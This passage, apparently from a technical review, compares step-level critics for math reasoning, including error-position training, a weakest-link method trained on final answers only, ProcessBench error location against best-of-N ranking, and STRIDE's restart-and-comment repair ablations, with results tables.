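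In training, a solution with the right answer has the loss −log S(T), which lowers h at every step. A solution with the wrong answer has the loss −log(1 − S(T)) − log p(z), where z is the labelled position of the first error. The first term lowers the predicted probability that the whole solution is sound, and the second raises the predicted probability that the first error is at step z.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues use "going wrong" to mean that the solution can no longer reach the right answer, so the definition excludes errors that the generator later repairs. The error positions come from Math-Shepherd's sampled completions, which are noisy.

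To see how much the positions mattered, the researchers withheld some of them from training. The critic, built on a 3B model, then chose among solutions to MATH500 problems.

| Wrong solutions with a labelled position | 8 candidates | 32 candidates | 128 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.0% | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 10% | 52.4% | 50.6% | 47.6% |
| 25% | 54.0% | 53.6% | 52.0% |
| 50% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 55.0% |
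| 100% | 53.0% | 56.6% | 56.6% |

As the pool grew, CRM's accuracy fell when it was trained without error positions and rose by almost four points when it was trained with all of them. The first row, CRM without positions, is an unusually weak baseline for judging whether learning to locate errors improves ranking. An ordinary outcome reward model trained on the same data reached 49.2% with 128 candidates, 11 points more. A wrong answer shows only that some step is wrong, so training CRM without positions may well raise h at a sound step. An ordinary step critic is a fairer baseline. It reached 54.6%, which is 2.0 points, or ten problems out of 500, below CRM with all positions.

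Jia and colleagues tried to locate errors using final answers alone. Their method treats a solution as only as good as its weakest link. The critic gives each prefix a probability p_t that it contains an error, and the prediction for the whole solution is a weighted average,

p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α).

Prefixes with a higher error probability get more weight, and α controls how much more. For probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the plain average is 0.40 and the maximum is 0.90. The weighted average is 0.54 with α = 1 and 0.87 with α = 0.2. Because every prefix keeps some weight, training encourages the critic to score the early ones properly, which training on the maximum alone did not.

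The labels still cover only whole solutions. The critic can learn from them to locate errors because sound prefixes also occur in solutions with the right answer, where training lowers their error probabilities. If right answers always came from sound reasoning, prefixes with errors would occur only in solutions with wrong answers. Jia and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the data and with a small enough α, the critic that minimises the loss labels every prefix correctly. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find that critic.

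The next table compares average F1 on ProcessBench for four critics built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

| Training signal | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (prompted, vote of eight) | 19.9 |
| Step labels from sampled completions | 27.8 |
| Final answers, weakest-link method | 40.2 |
| Human step labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |

The second and third critics learned from the same solutions, so they can be compared fairly. Training on only final answers instead of sampled step labels improved error location by 12 points. Zheng and colleagues also suspected that sampled labels caused the poor results of existing step critics.

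A solution can also reach the right final answer despite containing an error, and this happens more often on hard problems. The weakest-link critic scored 65.7 on GSM8K but 19.9 on Omni-MATH, where about half of the solutions with right answers contain an error.

Cleaner labels seem to remove much of the problem. In another experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a critic based on the newer Qwen3-4B on PRM800K, using only labels for whether each solution contained an error. It averaged 64.3 on ProcessBench, close to a critic trained on the full step labels. People still had to read the solutions to produce those labels, though recording whether a solution contains an error may take less effort than recording exactly where it is. The score is also slightly inflated, because α was set to 0.2, the value that did best on ProcessBench itself.

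### Location and ranking

Scalar scores may locate errors poorly and still work for best-of-N, which needs only the right order. Squaring every solution's score doesn't change which solution best-of-N chooses, but squaring a step's score of 0.7 gives 0.49, which falls below a cutoff of 0.5. Similarly, a critic that names the step after the real error fails on ProcessBench, but the mistake makes little difference to a ranking because the solution gets a low score either way.

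A critic that located every error perfectly would also recognise every error-free solution, so it would choose well whenever the pool contained one. Real critics are far from this. Jia and colleagues tested six critics, all built on the same 7B model, on both locating errors and ranking solutions. The last column shows best-of-N accuracy on MATH500, averaged over three generators and pools of 8, 32 and 64 candidates. Majority vote averaged 50.2%.

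| Critic | F1, GSM8K part | F1, average | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 65.7 | 40.2 | 55.2% |
| SCAN | 60.6 | 29.1 | 54.2% |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.2 | 27.8 | 53.8% |
| PQM | 55.7 | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| ImplicitPRM | 45.2 | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| OmegaPRM | 44.8 | 30.8 | 46.1% |

(SCAN cleans up the labels from sampled completions, PQM learns the order of the step scores within a solution, and ImplicitPRM computes its scores from a ratio of probabilities, as V-STaR does.)

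The weakest-link critic is best at both locating errors and choosing answers, but average F1 is otherwise a poor predictor of how well a critic chooses answers. Math-Shepherd is the worst of the six at locating errors and the third best at choosing answers. The rank correlation between the last two columns is only 0.14 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), and it falls to −0.5 without the weakest-link critic.

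In the GSM8K column, however, the six critics rank in the same order as they do in best-of-N. This may be because solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are rare in GSM8K, though they are common in the harder parts of ProcessBench. Critics get credit on ProcessBench for rejecting these solutions, while in best-of-N they count as successes.

The rule for combining step scores may also have affected the order, since the top three critics ranked solutions by the product of their step scores and the bottom three by the minimum. Earlier comparisons found that the rule makes little difference, but they used other critics. With only six critics, the match could also be a coincidence.

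### Location and repair

The location of an error is more useful for repairing a solution than for choosing among solutions. If the error is at step 6 of 10, the generator can keep the first five steps and rewrite the rest. Tyen and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models were poor at finding errors in reasoning but could fix them once told where they were. This suggests that the main obstacle is finding the error, which accurate step scores could help overcome.

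STRIDE is a newer test, but it measures the effect on training. It trains a generator together with a critic that writes comments. When the generator fails a problem on every attempt, the critic identifies the first wrong step, and the generator tries again from that point with the critic's comments in its prompt. The generator also restarts from each earlier step, in case the critic picked the wrong one or the trouble began sooner. Successful retries then improve the generator.

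Zhang, Ma and colleagues removed parts of this procedure in turn. The correction rate in the table measures how often a retry turned a failed attempt into a correct one.

| Restart from | Comments | Correction rate | MATH500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restarts | – | – | 74.6% |
| The named step | No | 1.2% | 74.8% |
| The named step | Yes | 3.4% | 78.5% |
| The named step and all earlier ones | No | 3.8% | 79.1% |
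| The named step and all earlier ones | Yes | 6.8% | 84.6% |

The location alone barely helped here, and comments nearly tripled the correction rate. This doesn't necessarily contradict Tyen's finding, because Tyen's models received the true location, while the locations here were often wrong. GPT-5, acting as judge, rated the critic's accuracy at locating errors at 8% early in training and 68% at the end. The generator had also failed these problems every time, so even a correct location might not have been enough.

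Restarting from several steps without comments worked slightly better than one restart with comments. Some of that gain may come from making more attempts, but the result also suggests that knowing roughly where an error is helps if the system allows for the critic being a few steps off.

The last two rows differ only in the comments, so they give the cleanest estimate of the comments' contribution, which was 5.5 points. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared STRIDE with TANGO, an earlier method that converts a critic's written verdicts into numerical step rewards. TANGO's critic was about as accurate as STRIDE's, and TANGO reached 81.4%. This was 3.2 points below the full STRIDE method, but above STRIDE with only comments or only multiple restarts.
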